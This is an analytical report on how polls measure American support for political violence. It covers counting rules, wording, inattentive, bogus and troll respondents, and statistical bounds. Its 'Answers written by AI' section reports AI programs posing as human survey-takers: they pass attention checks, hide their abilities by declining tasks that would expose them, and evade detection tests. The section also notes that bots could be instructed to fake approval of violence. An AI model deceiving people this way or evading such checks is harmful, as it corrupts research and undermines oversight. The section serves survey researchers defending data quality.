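After the killing of Charlie Kirk, the institute ran another survey, asking 1,055 adults about Trump and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. The Daily Wire's *Women Are More Likely To Support Political Assassinations, Poll Shows* quotes the question as "How unjustified or justified would someone be if they killed Donald Trump?" According to Fox News, the scale now ran from 0 to 6, and the institute counted any answer above 0.

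The results were much higher. Among women, 57.1 percent saw some justification for killing Trump and 54.7 percent for killing Mamdani. Among men, the figures were 50.1 and 45.2 percent. Nightingale reports in *Women up to 21% more likely to support political killings than men* that 66 percent saw some justification for killing at least one of the two.

If about half the sample were women, roughly 54 percent of respondents gave some justification for killing Trump and 50 percent for killing Mamdani. Those shares add up to 104 percent, but only 66 percent gave some justification for killing at least one of them, so about 38 percent must have done so for both, even though the two men have little in common politically. Among respondents left of center, 40.4 percent gave some justification for killing Mamdani, a socialist.

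Joel Finkelstein, who directs the institute, sees this overlap as a sign of a moral crisis that goes beyond party, and the institute wrote of a "generalized acceptance of political murder". The overlap could also arise because many people choose an answer above zero no matter whom the question names. A comparison question about killing a randomly chosen private citizen would have helped to separate these explanations. If 35 percent of respondents also gave that "some justification", the overlap would mostly reflect how people use the scale, whereas a figure of 3 percent would make the institute's alarm look much better founded.

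The finding that women scored higher has a similar problem. The Daily Wire notes that women commit roughly 13 percent of killings in the United States. Their higher scores could reflect a real shift, as the institute believes, or women may be less likely to choose the very end of a scale. Comparing how many men and women chose answers above the midpoint would be a quick way to check.

Coverage of this wave also blurs the difference between percentages and percentage points. The figure for Mamdani was 54.7 percent among women and 45.2 percent among men, a gap of 9.5 points. Nightingale calls it "a 21 percent gap" because the women's figure is 21 percent higher, but many readers will take that to mean 21 points. In an April follow-up, the institute asked 1,233 people about killing "a powerful political leader", and 41 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans saw at least some justification.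 That gap is 12 points, but the Democratic figure is also, by coincidence, 41 percent higher than the Republican one, and Finkelstein similarly told Fox News that endorsement was "41% more" on the left.

### Polls on political violence in general

Other pollsters have mostly reported lower figures, often much lower. Just after Kirk's killing in September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked whether it is "ever justified for citizens to resort to violence" for political ends. Eleven percent said it can be, and 72 percent said never. In a separate question about celebration rather than justification, 8 percent said it is usually or always acceptable to be happy about the death of a public figure one opposes.

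The best sample comes from PRRI, a nonprofit that studies religion and politics. For *Political Violence in America* (2026), PRRI interviewed 5,547 members of a probability panel and 188 people from opt-in panels in November and December 2025. According to its slides (PRRI 2026), it asked respondents whether several actions are justified to advance important political goals when people who share their beliefs carry them out. Five percent agreed that killing a political opponent who posed a clear danger to the country would be justified, and 7 percent agreed about damaging or destroying property as a form of protest.

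The same survey included a much older PRRI item, the statement that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. OPB's *Agreement that political violence may be necessary to right the country grows* (2025) describes an NPR poll of more than 1,400 people that included a similar question, whether Americans may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track. Agreement among independents had risen to 25 percent, from 18 percent the year before.

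The Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025 asked young Americans whether political violence is acceptable in each of five circumstances. Claremont McKenna College reports that 39 percent accepted it in at least one. The Polarization Research Lab's *One in Ten Americans Support or Are Indifferent to the Murder* (2025) reports much lower support for a specific murder, in which the killer chose the victim for being Jewish. Across 6,000 interviews, 2.8 percent directly supported it, which the lab says is close to the support it finds for political violence.

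| Poll | Wording | Act and victim | Answer options | Sample | Counted as support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's later wave, in The Daily Wire | How unjustified or justified the killer would be | Killing Trump | Seven points | 1,055, not random | All but the lowest point | 57% of women, 50% of men |
| Institute, December 2024, by Finkelstein and colleagues | How justified the killing was | Shooting Brian Thompson | Seven points | 1,021, commercial online panel | All but the lowest point | 44% |
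| Institute, April 2025, in The Christian Post | How acceptable it is "in protest" | Destroying a Tesla dealership | Scale | 1,264, not random | "At least somewhat" acceptable | 39.8% |
| Harvard Youth Poll, in Claremont McKenna College | Whether it is acceptable in five circumstances | "Political violence", no victim | Five separate items | Young Americans | Accepting at least one | 39% |
| Institute, April 2025, in The Christian Post | How justified the murder would be | Murdering Musk | Seven points | 1,264, not random | All but the lowest point | 31.6% |
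| NPR poll, in OPB | Americans "may have to" use it | "Violence", no victim | Agree or disagree | 1,400+, phone, text and online | Agreeing | 25% of independents |
| PRRI | Patriots "may have to" use it | "Violence", no victim | Degrees of agreement | 5,547, nearly all probability panel | Agreeing | 19% of Republicans, 17% of Democrats |
| YouGov | Whether it is "ever justified" | "Violence", no victim | Can be, never, unsure | 2,646, opt-in panel | "Can be" | 11% |
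| PRRI | Justified for people who share my beliefs | Damaging property | Five degrees of agreement | As above | Mostly or completely agreeing | 7% |
| PRRI | Justified for people who share my beliefs | Killing a dangerous political opponent | Five degrees of agreement | As above | Mostly or completely agreeing | 5% |
| Polarization Research Lab | Support for the murder | Antisemitic murder | Support and indifference reported separately | 6,000 interviews, opt-in panel | Support | 2.8% |

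### How counting changes the result

Much of the spread in the table disappears when the answers are counted in the same way. In the PRRI question about killing an opponent, 3 percent completely agreed, 2 percent mostly agreed, 10 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, 9 percent mostly disagreed and 74 percent completely disagreed. PRRI counts the first two groups, which gives 5 percent. The institute's rule would count everyone except those who completely disagreed, which gives 24 percent. For damaging property, the same change would raise the figure from 7 percent to 29 percent.

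The rule has a similar effect elsewhere. YouGov's 11 percent becomes 28 percent if it includes everyone who didn't say "never", many of whom were unsure or preferred not to answer. The Polarization Research Lab's own headline, "One in Ten", combines the 2.8 percent who supported the murder with the 8.3 percent who were indifferent.

The loose counts are 24 percent for PRRI's question about a dangerous opponent, 28 percent for YouGov and 31.6 percent for Musk's murder. The strict counts are 3 percent who completely agreed in the PRRI poll and a little over 4 percent who called Musk's murder completely justified. The match is rough because the scales and victims differ, but it suggests that a pollster who asked about AI executives could probably report a high or low figure depending on which answers they counted. Counting doesn't explain all the differences, however, since the Thompson figure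 and the later wave are well above 32 percent even when compared with other loose counts.

Sample type probably matters less here than one might expect, because YouGov and the institute both used non-random samples and their headline figures still differ at least threefold.

### How wording changes the result

PRRI's survey gives the cleanest evidence on wording because the same people answered both kinds of question. Nearly a fifth of each party agreed that patriots may have to resort to violence, but only 5 percent of all respondents agreed with the statement about killing a dangerous opponent. The "may have to" statement is partly a forecast, so a pacifist who fears violence is coming could agree with it. Karlyn Bowman, a polling analyst whom Jacobson (2026) interviewed for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, points out that "patriot" also sounds conservative, which may have raised agreement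 among Republicans.

When a poll question doesn't name a violent act, respondents have to imagine one. In one YouGov poll, 65 percent of Americans accepted violence in self-defense and 10 percent accepted it for political goals, so a question about "violence" that doesn't exclude self-defense could greatly overstate support for political violence. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, a research institute at Ohio State University, cites a poll reported by POLITICO in which 24 percent saw "some instances where violence is justified". In *Support for Violence in the U.S* (2025), IDEA researcher Kennedy put two questions based on YouGov's to a separate sample of 502 people and had an AI system interview them about their answers. Kennedy found far fewer people who endorsed political violence than recent polls had suggested.

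The institute's question about "a powerful political leader" has a related weakness, since it doesn't specify the leader or country. A writer at the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who firmly opposes political assassination, conceded that it might be morally defensible under a despotic government. A respondent thinking of a foreign dictator could reasonably say the same.

Polls also get a higher result when they ask about several situations and count anyone who accepts violence in at least one. In the Harvard poll, 39 percent of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one of five circumstances, but only 10 percent accepted it in three or more. 28 percent accepted it when the government violates individual rights, and between 10 and 12 percent did so in each of the other four circumstances (a fraudulent election, extremist beliefs, someone else encouraging violence, and failed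 peaceful protest). Adding circumstances can only raise the "at least one" figure, so a poll that listed 20 would presumably have found more than 39 percent.

Poll results also depend on whether the question names a cause. Jacobson reports that in polling by the Chicago Project on Security and Threats, a research group on political violence, more than 27 percent of Democrats said violence was justified to remove Trump from office, and 22 percent of Republicans said it was justified to keep trans women out of girls' sports. In a Marquette University poll that named no cause, the figures were 15 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans. A CNN commentator claimed that 25 percent of the Democratic Party finds political violence appropriate, but in Marquette's data that figure applies to people who call themselves "very liberal".

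Polls about a specific victim usually find that fewer people justify the violence, at least under strict counting. But Fischman's *22% of Americans Under 30 Say Killing Charlie Kirk Was Justified* reports that 12 percent of 1,583 people surveyed within 24 hours of the killing called it justified, which is higher than PRRI's figure for an unnamed opponent. Among people under 30, the figure was 22 percent. In a poll about an attack on an AI executive, the victim's name and fame could therefore raise or lower the result.

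Draeger's account of YouGov's polling shows that a change in question wording can look like a change in public opinion. In 2017, 8 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said that violence was at least "a little" justified to advance political goals. By 2020, the figures were 33 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans. YouGov then stopped asking the question in that way, and its 2025 version produced 11 percent overall. A plot of all three years would show tolerance quadrupling and then falling by two-thirds. The rise may be real, but much of the fall is probably due to the new wording.

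### The case for counting slight justification

The institute counts every answer above the bottom of the scale because its researchers believe public indifference is enough to encourage an attacker. They wrote in City Journal that assassins often strike when they think "a critical share of the public" will tolerate the killing or even see it as justified. On this view, the prohibition on murder protects people because it is absolute, and someone who moves from "completely unjustified" to "mostly unjustified" has begun to weigh reasons for killing a person.

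PRRI's long-running item gives this argument some support. The share who completely disagreed that patriots may have to resort to violence fell from 57 percent in December 2022 to 49 percent in September 2025 and 41 percent in December 2025. According to Jacobson, most of those who moved went to "mostly disagree", so a pollster who counted only agreement would have missed most of the change. PRRI's sample is also far better than the institute's. The weaker disagreement deserves attention, although the item is about a prediction as much as a moral judgment.

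The argument still doesn't justify the headline, because it depends on what would-be attackers believe about the public, and the City Journal article offers no evidence about that. If the researchers are right, exaggerating public support for violence is itself dangerous. A potential attacker who hears that 31 percent of Americans see some justification for murdering Musk may imagine more than 80 million sympathizers. The share who called it completely justified corresponds to about 11 million, and even that may be too high if some of them answered carelessly.

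An answer of 2, for slight justification, also has to reflect a real attitude to matter. A researcher could test that by asking the same people again two weeks later. If most of those who chose 2 had moved to 1, and a similar number had moved from 1 to 2, the answer would be weak evidence of anyone's morals. The institute could also publish the share at every point of the scale, so that readers who share its concern could count from 2 and everyone else could count from 5.

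### Checks for a new headline figure

- Find the exact question and answer options. If the pollster won't publish them, ignore the figure.
- See which answers count as support, and look for the share at each point of the scale. Be especially wary of "at least somewhat".
- Check whose answers the percentage describes. A figure for liberals or people under 30 often turns into a figure for Americans by the second retelling.
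- Look for a specific act and victim. If respondents accepted violence in "at least one" situation, read the results for each situation separately.
- Look for a comparison item, such as the same question about a victim whom nobody has a reason to attack.
- Check how the pollster recruited respondents, how it dealt with careless ones, and how many people are in any subgroup. With 70 people, a result of 82 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points even in a random sample.
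- For a claimed rise, make sure the wording, panel and counting rule stayed the same, and work out the change in percentage points.
- If the headline mentions AI, make sure the question did too.

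## Correcting for inattentive and insincere respondents

Some people answer surveys without reading the questions, and others read them and give false answers. Both distort estimates of rare attitudes much more than estimates of common ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 respondents really think a firebombing was justified. Careless answers can remove at most those 20 from the count but can add any of the other 980, so nearly all the errors raise the estimate.

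### How much random answers add

If inattentive respondents answer at random, a simple formula gives the size of the effect:

measured share = attentive share × true support + inattentive share × chance that a random answer counts as support

True support here means support among people who read the question. On a seven-point scale where every answer above 1 counts, a random answer has a 6 in 7 chance of counting, or about 86 percent. If true support is 2 percent and 10 percent of the sample answers at random, the measured share is

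0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 86% = 1.8% + 8.6% = 10.4%

The poll overstates support fivefold, and more than four in five of its apparent supporters never read the question. Other ways of asking the question and counting the answers produce smaller errors. The table holds true support at 2 percent throughout to isolate the effect of random answers.

| Scale and counting rule | Chance that a random answer counts | Measured share |
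|---|---|---|
| Seven points, all but the lowest | 6 in 7 | 10.4% |
| Five points, all but the lowest | 4 in 5 | 9.8% |
| Yes or no | 1 in 2 | 6.8% |
| Five points with a neutral middle, top two | 2 in 5 | 5.8% |
| Seven points, only the highest | 1 in 7 | 3.2% |

Inattentive respondents barely affect estimates of common attitudes. If 60 percent of attentive people favor a law and a tenth of the sample answers yes or no at random, the poll will show 59 percent support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries about how governments should regulate AI, only about 61 percent of respondents passed a demanding attention check, a question whose correct answer shows that the respondent read the material. Dropping everyone else barely changed the results. A panel can therefore work well for questions about AI policy and still be useless for measuring a rare attitude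 like tolerance for violence.

The Network Contagion Research Institute used the seven-point rule for its figure of about 31 percent on the murder of Elon Musk. If there were no true support, about 36 percent of the sample would have to answer at random to produce that result (31 divided by 0.86), which is high but not unheard of. But that many random answers would put about 5 percent of the sample on the highest point of the scale, and only a little over 4 percent chose it. Even if all of those answers were random, only about 30 percent of the sample would be answering at random, which would account for about 26 of the 31 points. Careless answers could therefore explain much of the 31 percent but probably not all of it, unless careless people tend to avoid the top of the scale.

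Solving the formula for true support requires a more precise measure of inattention than almost any researcher can get. In the 10.4 percent example, a researcher who thinks 8 percent of the sample was inattentive will calculate true support of 3.8 percent, while one who thinks it was 12 percent will get 0.1 percent.

### Four experiments on political violence

Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, tested how much inattention and vague questions had inflated earlier estimates. They ran four survey experiments in 2021 with a total of 4,904 Democrats and Republicans from Qualtrics and YouGov panels. The first survey began two days after the Capitol riot of 6 January.

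In the first experiment, respondents read a news story based on one of two real attacks, in which either a Democrat drove into Republicans registering voters in Florida or a Republican drove through Democratic protesters in Oregon. The second experiment used an invented murder in Iowa, and the third repeated the second on YouGov's panel. In the first two experiments, some respondents read a version with no political motive.

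After the story, an engagement test asked respondents to name the state where the attack happened, which both the headline and the text had given. Westwood and colleagues counted anyone who answered incorrectly as disengaged, which this report calls inattentive. On the Qualtrics panels, they had already removed people who failed an earlier attention check or rushed through the survey, so those who failed the engagement test had passed the usual data-quality checks.

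| Political versions of the story | Car attack | Murder (Qualtrics) | Murder (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the engagement test | 31% | 19% | 19% |
| Called it justified: everyone | 21.1% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Called it justified: passed the test | 12.1% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Called it justified: failed the test | 37.9% | 33.8% | 28.3% |
| Wanted criminal charges: passed the test | 92.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
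| Wanted criminal charges: failed the test | 79.9% | 86.8% | 85.5% |

People who failed the test were about five to eight times as likely to call the murder justified. The political motive mattered much less. When the attacker had no political motive, 20.6 percent of all respondents still said the car attack was justified, and 6.7 percent said the murder was. A survey about an AI executive would need the same comparison before anyone could attribute its result to AI.

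The people who failed the check weren't all guessing, because coin flips would have produced 50 percent "justified" answers, not 28 to 38 percent. If some flipped a coin and the rest answered like the attentive group, the coin-flippers made up between half and two-thirds of those who failed. So many of the people who failed said yes to criminal charges that at most 26 to 40 percent can have been flipping coins on that question. Westwood and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since saying that a criminal should face charges takes less thought than making a moral judgment. Another possible explanation is that many of these people had read the story and only forgot which state it took place in.

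In the fourth experiment, respondents read that a man called Jon James Fishnick faced sentencing for a politically motivated crime against a member of the opposing party. The researchers told each respondent the exact crime, which they varied at random, and asked for a sentence. Nearly half chose community service, the lightest option, for protesting without a permit or for vandalism, and 20 to 25 percent chose it for throwing rocks and injuring someone. Among attentive respondents, only 3.8 percent chose it for arson, 4.6 percent for assault with a deadly weapon and 2.6 percent for murder. Most of them wanted more than 20 years in prison for murder, and on average respondents supported a pardon only for minor crimes. Attentive and inattentive respondents proposed similar sentences.

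Arson is the closest of these crimes to the attack on Sam Altman's home. But only about 170 people read about each crime, so 3.8 percent is six or seven respondents. A person who opposes prison may also still think arson is wrong.

Inattention also inflates correlations, because a careless person tends to be careless on every question. Westwood and colleagues give an invented example in which 15 percent of attentive people with some trait support violence, compared with 5 percent of those without it, a gap of 10 points. If a fifth of the sample is inattentive, and 80 percent of those people appear to have the trait and 80 percent appear to support violence, the measured gap is almost 22 points. In their real data, support for violence was 82 points higher for the most aggressive personality than for the least aggressive when they included everyone and used an older, general question. Dropping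 inattentive people reduced the difference to 67 points, and asking about the specific crime reduced it to 20. A correlation between fear of AI and support for attacks could be inflated in the same way.

The paper's best-known comparison is between a median of 18.5 percent across earlier estimates and 2.9 percent across its own. The earlier estimates all used a question by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason about how far respondents think their own party is justified in using violence to advance its goals. Westwood and colleagues also put that question to their own respondents. In the YouGov experiment, 23 percent of all respondents and 19 percent of attentive ones endorsed violence. In the two Qualtrics experiments, 21 and 26 percent of attentive respondents did. Most of the gap between the medians therefore seems to come from asking about a specific act, and less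 of it from removing careless answers than the paper's emphasis suggests.

### The exchange with Kalmoe and Mason

In *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* (July 2022), Kalmoe and Mason accused the paper of attacking a straw man. They wrote that their book had already shown that only a small minority holds violent views on most questions, and that wording changes the answers. Violent responses to their questions ranged from the 1 percent who reported their own physical aggression in politics to the 80 percent who approved of the violence of the American Revolution. They argued that inattention can't be driving results that vary so much with the details of the question.

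That is a good argument that inattention doesn't explain everything. If only 1 percent say yes to a yes-or-no question, at most 2 percent can have been answering it at random. But inattention varies between questions and surveys, and even if random answers added the same few points to every question, the results would still vary widely and the rarest attitudes would look much more common than they are.

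Kalmoe and Mason's objection to the engagement test is stronger. The name of a state is a minor detail in a passage of about 100 words, and the paper's own supplement mislabeled the states. Kalmoe and Mason agreed that researchers should discard truly inattentive people, but argued that missing a detail doesn't make an opinion insincere, and that aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to endorse violence. If they are right, dropping everyone who fails the test removes some of the people the survey is trying to count.

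In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues answered that they had not simply discarded inattentive respondents, because their paper also calculated how high support could be if those respondents held quite different views. They said the results held with other attention checks. They also cited a separate survey by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, which found upward bias using a different check and different questions. They added that comparisons over time are also distorted if the share of inattentive respondents changes. Finally, they noted that when Kalmoe and Mason asked supporters of "violence" what they had in mind, the answers ranged from assault to property crime, and some weren't violent at all.

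The two sides agree that specific questions are better and that careless answers can inflate results, but they still disagree about why people who fail attention checks report more aggression. Aggressive people may be less attentive, or careless people may look aggressive because they click high numbers on every scale. Both explanations fit the data, but researchers could distinguish them with reversed items, such as "I rarely lose my temper" alongside "I get into fights". An aggressive person will reject the first and agree with the second, while someone clicking high numbers will agree with both.

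### Bounds on the true share

A researcher who doesn't know what inattentive people really think can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values the share can take under a stated assumption. If nobody in the inattentive group holds the view, the population share is at its lowest. If as many of them hold it as the researcher considers possible, it is at its highest:

lowest = attentive share × support among the attentive

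highest = lowest + inattentive share × highest plausible support among the inattentive

When 81 percent of respondents are attentive and 3 percent of those support violence, support in the whole sample is at least 2.4 percent. The upper limit is 21.4 percent if all of the inattentive respondents could be supporters, and 6.2 percent if at most 20 percent of them could be.

Westwood and colleagues calculated such ranges for support for the murderer in the YouGov experiment, among people who read that the murderer belonged to their own party. The ranges also allow for sampling error, which widens them. Among attentive respondents the range was 1.76 to 4.22 percent. With no assumption about how many inattentive respondents supported the murderer, it was 0.94 to 24.95 percent. With that share capped at 20 percent, roughly the median in earlier research, it was 0.94 to 6.86 percent.

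The often-quoted ceiling of 6.86 percent applies to the question about support. With the same cap, the range for the question about whether the killing was justified was 2.63 to 10.14 percent. Researchers measuring the share of people who consider violence justified should expect bounds closer to the second range.

The bounds also show how much the dispute with Kalmoe and Mason matters for a specific murder. In the YouGov experiment, the estimate is the raw 10.1 percent if we accept every inattentive respondent's answer, and about 4.7 percent if we assume that none of them thought the murder was justified. Careful researchers could disagree about where the true figure falls in that range, but the whole range is well below a third of the country.

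The cap is the weak point because it is a judgment, and 20 percent may be too low if aggressive people do fail checks more often. A researcher could base the cap on evidence by contacting a random sample of those who failed and having an interviewer ask them the questions again. Reducing inattention also narrows the gap between the bounds, which (leaving sampling error aside) equals the inattentive share multiplied by the cap. With a cap of 20 percent, no more than 5 percent of the sample can be inattentive if the gap is to stay within one percentage point.

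### When the attention check is wrong

These bounds assume that the check sorts people correctly, which no check does. Some inattentive people pass by luck, and some attentive people fail because they misread the instructions. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reexamined an experiment that had used four checks. Pass rates ranged from 69 to 81 percent, and the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, whereas perfect measures of the same attentiveness would all have agreed.

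Inattentive people who pass a check by luck distort the estimate most when the attitude is rare. Suppose 80 percent of a sample is attentive, 95 percent of those people pass a check, and half of the inattentive people also pass. On the seven-point rule, with 2 percent true support, the uncleaned estimate is 18.7 percent. Keeping only those who pass lowers it to 11.7 percent. Requiring people to pass three such checks lowers it to 4.9 percent but removes one attentive person in seven.

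With three checks, researchers can also estimate how often the checks misclassify people. Passing or failing three checks gives eight possible patterns, and because their shares add up to 100 percent, researchers have seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the attentive share and two error rates for each check (how often attentive people fail it and how often inattentive people pass it). Nakamura and Imai show that the attentive share can then be worked out if errors on the checks are unrelated among equally attentive people. Poor English would break that condition if it made people fail all three, so the checks should differ in kind. Nakamura and Imai built their method to measure the effects of experiments. Researchers who use it to estimate the share of people who consider violence justified would also have to assume that errors on the checks are unrelated to views on violence.

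The checks should come before the questions about violence and use neutral material. In their first three experiments, Westwood and colleagues tested people's memory of the violent story itself, so the story could have affected who passed. In the fourth, they used an unrelated story that came first. But early checks may change how people answer later questions.

Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, used software instead of attention checks to find respondents whose answers don't fit together. Across nine survey datasets, this worked best when the survey asked several overlapping questions about the same thing. In a survey about violence, the software could wrongly identify sincere supporters of firebombing as inattentive, because their answers are also unusual. Researchers could reduce that risk by running the software only on questions unrelated to violence,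 and by flagging the people it identifies instead of deleting them.

### Bogus respondents and trolls

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) describes bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish and collect the reward. Mercer asked 11,114 people on an opt-in panel four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, 9 percent said they received payments from a federal railroad agency that closed in 1920, 8 percent said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6 percent said they used a social network that doesn't exist. In all, 18 percent said yes to at least one question.

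Many inattentive or insincere respondents say yes to almost anything, which distorts results more than guessing would. If 7 percent of a sample says yes to every question, at least 7 percent will say that an attack was justified, even if nobody believes it. One remedy is to ask a random half of the sample whether the attack was justified and the other half whether it was wrong. People who always say yes will inflate the share calling it justified in the first half and the share calling it wrong in the second, so comparing the two results gives a rough estimate of how many such people there are.

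Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. The first dropped everyone who failed a trap question, the second used a commercial screening service, and the third kept only people the researchers could match to a file of registered voters. The last column of the table shows the average boost an answer gets from being listed first, which should be close to zero if people read the options.

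| Screening | People kept | Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | Same, claimed to be 18–29 | Boost from being listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,114 | 7% | 10% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 1% | 2% at most | 3 points |
| Commercial service | 5,745 | 2% | 4% | 4 points |
| Voter file | 3,977 | 12% | 25% | 9 points |

Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse, because honest people often refused to give a name and address, while many bogus respondents gave details good enough to match. Trap questions are cheap and did at least as well as the commercial service, so a survey on violence should include several. The remaining 3-point boost suggests that trap questions don't catch everyone. Mercer also notes that the usual checks, for people who finish too fast or choose the same option every time, miss most bogus respondents.

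Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers seek out those groups and claiming to belong to one qualifies a person for more surveys. False ages can make a poll show a generational divide that doesn't exist. Suppose a poll has 170 honest respondents under 30, 780 honest older ones and 50 bogus ones, 30 of whom say they are under 30. If 2 percent of the honest respondents in each age group say an attack is justified, and all the bogus ones do, the poll will show 17 percent support among the young and 4 percent among everyone else.

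Inattentive or insincere respondents seem to have distorted at least two other surveys. In December 2023 a poll by The Economist and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong, and UnHerd reports that the Pew Research Center put the figure at about 3 percent. In March 2026 the Bible Society withdrew a widely reported study of rising church attendance in Britain, especially among the young. The study had put monthly attendance at 12 percent, up from 8 percent in 2018. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* explains that YouGov had found fraudulent respondents concentrated in the groups the survey emphasized. According to Pew Research Center, the British Social Attitudes survey found that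 6 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds were Christian churchgoers in 2024, compared with 8 percent in 2018.

The Network Contagion Research Institute also used a commercial online panel for its survey on the killing of Brian Thompson, which produced a high figure for young adults. Nobody should repeat a figure like that until a probability panel has confirmed it. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) says that opt-in polls produce errors for young adults and for rare things such as support for political violence. For the claim about violence, however, it links to the 2022 paper by Westwood and colleagues, so it isn't a second source for that claim.

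Unlike inattentive respondents, trolls read the question and lie for fun, so an engagement test won't necessarily catch them. Westwood and colleagues looked for trolls in the YouGov experiment by asking about shark bites, reasoning that claims above the known rate must be jokes. They classified about 2.7 percent of the sample (51 people) as trolls, 17 of whom passed the engagement test. Another 3.6 percent were partisan cheerleaders, who give false answers to show loyalty to their side, and about half of them passed. Removing both groups lowered average support only from 1.42 to 1.39.

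Even if the average changes little, trolls could substantially inflate estimates of support for murder. If every troll claimed to support a murder, that alone would add 2.7 points, about as much as the paper's median estimate for all support. A survey about AI executives should therefore ask a few questions about very unlikely experiences unrelated to violence, and publish the results with and without the people who claim them. Cheerleading is harder to detect. Someone may call the attack on Altman justified just to show contempt for him. Asking beforehand how people feel about AI companies may help by letting them express that contempt separately.

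### Answers written by AI

Attention checks do not screen out a capable AI program. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that took surveys on its own, using an invented age, income and education and remembering its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, so trap questions about impossible feats don't catch it either. It also hid its abilities by declining 97.7 percent of tasks that are easy for AI and very hard for people, such as reciting the Constitution. The program ran mainly on o4-mini, a model far weaker than those available in late 2026.

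Removing people who fail attention checks can make the problem of AI responses worse. If a sample of 1,000 contains 100 AI responses and 200 inattentive people, dropping the inattentive people raises the AI share from 10 to 12.5 percent.

AI respondents could raise or lower measured tolerance. On a questionnaire about wanting to see society torn down, Westwood's program averaged 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7 and never endorsed two of the items, probably because its developers had trained it to avoid antisocial answers. If programs like that made up a fifth of a sample and never justified violence, true support of 2 percent would be measured as 1.6 percent. But someone who wanted to exaggerate public support for violence could instruct the programs to approve of it. Adding 20 such responses to an honest sample of 1,000 would nearly double measured support, from 2 to 3.9 percent.

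Researchers disagree about how often AI programs answer online surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI programs and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that the programs often failed and people rarely did. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. Online, the rate was 6 percent on Prolific, 8.6 percent on Verasight, 19.6 percent on Qualtrics and 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the respondents who failed were probably people pasting in text.

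A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged suspected AI use in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16 percent from Mechanical Turk. The study used participants with good records, and Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't test Prolific's detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing checks in a single survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a managed panel. They also want researchers to distinguish people who get help from a chatbot from programs that answer alone, which matters here because a person who uses a chatbot to write an open-ended answer may still have chosen "justified" sincerely.

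Paid human fraud may well remain a larger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey accounts, in which people who know little English take American surveys for money and look like bots in the data.

For a survey on violence, a probability panel is the best defense against inattentive and insincere respondents, because people can earn very little by cheating on it. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts on opt-in panels could in theory earn $30,000 a month, compared with about $22 for a member of its own probability panel.

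Researchers who have to use an opt-in panel can record how people type, which was the most effective test in the study by Zhang and colleagues. They can also hide instructions in transparent text that only software will read. Software that judges the wording of answers is a poor substitute. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that it does little better than chance against programs that imitate a whole person. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends asking respondents whether they used AI, and found that AI programs often answered yes. A program instructed to conceal this will answer no, so the question mainly identifies people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

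These tests will stop working unless researchers keep changing them. One program in the study by Zhang and colleagues, built with full knowledge of the tests, escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 the survey paid, but in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that such costs are falling fast. They suggest cameras and biometric checks, but warn that people with reasons to avoid identification will refuse them. In a survey about firebombing, those refusals could remove some of the people who approve of it.

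## Writing questions that people read the same way

Real people who answer honestly and pay attention can still understand a question differently from how the pollster meant it. On 24 September 2025, Kennedy, the IDEA researcher who borrowed two questions from YouGov, tried to find out how often this happens. Immediately after each answer, an AI program asked the 502 participants up to five open questions about what the words had meant to them and which situations they had pictured.

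### What respondents had in mind

Seventy-three people (14.5 percent) said that violence for political goals can sometimes be justified. Many of them were thinking of historical events, such as the American Revolution or the French resistance to the Nazis, and others imagined a future military takeover. Only 15 people, just under 3 percent of the sample, had the present-day United States in mind. Sixty-three of the 73 described violence as a last resort.

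People also read the question about happiness in different ways. About 10.7 percent said it is acceptable to be happy about the death of a public figure one opposes, but 15 of those 54 people volunteered that they were against violence. One said that murder wasn't okay and added, "But that wasn't the question." Twenty meant relief rather than celebration. Some had Osama bin Laden or Hitler in mind, and two mentioned Henry Kissinger, who died of natural causes at 100. By Kennedy's count, about 3.2 percent of the sample accepted celebrating the death of a figure like Charlie Kirk or Donald Trump.

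This problem would probably be worse for a question about AI. Someone who reads "Could violence against an AI company ever be justified?" may think of a film in which machines have taken over, and answer yes even if they have no sympathy for the man at Sam Altman's gate.

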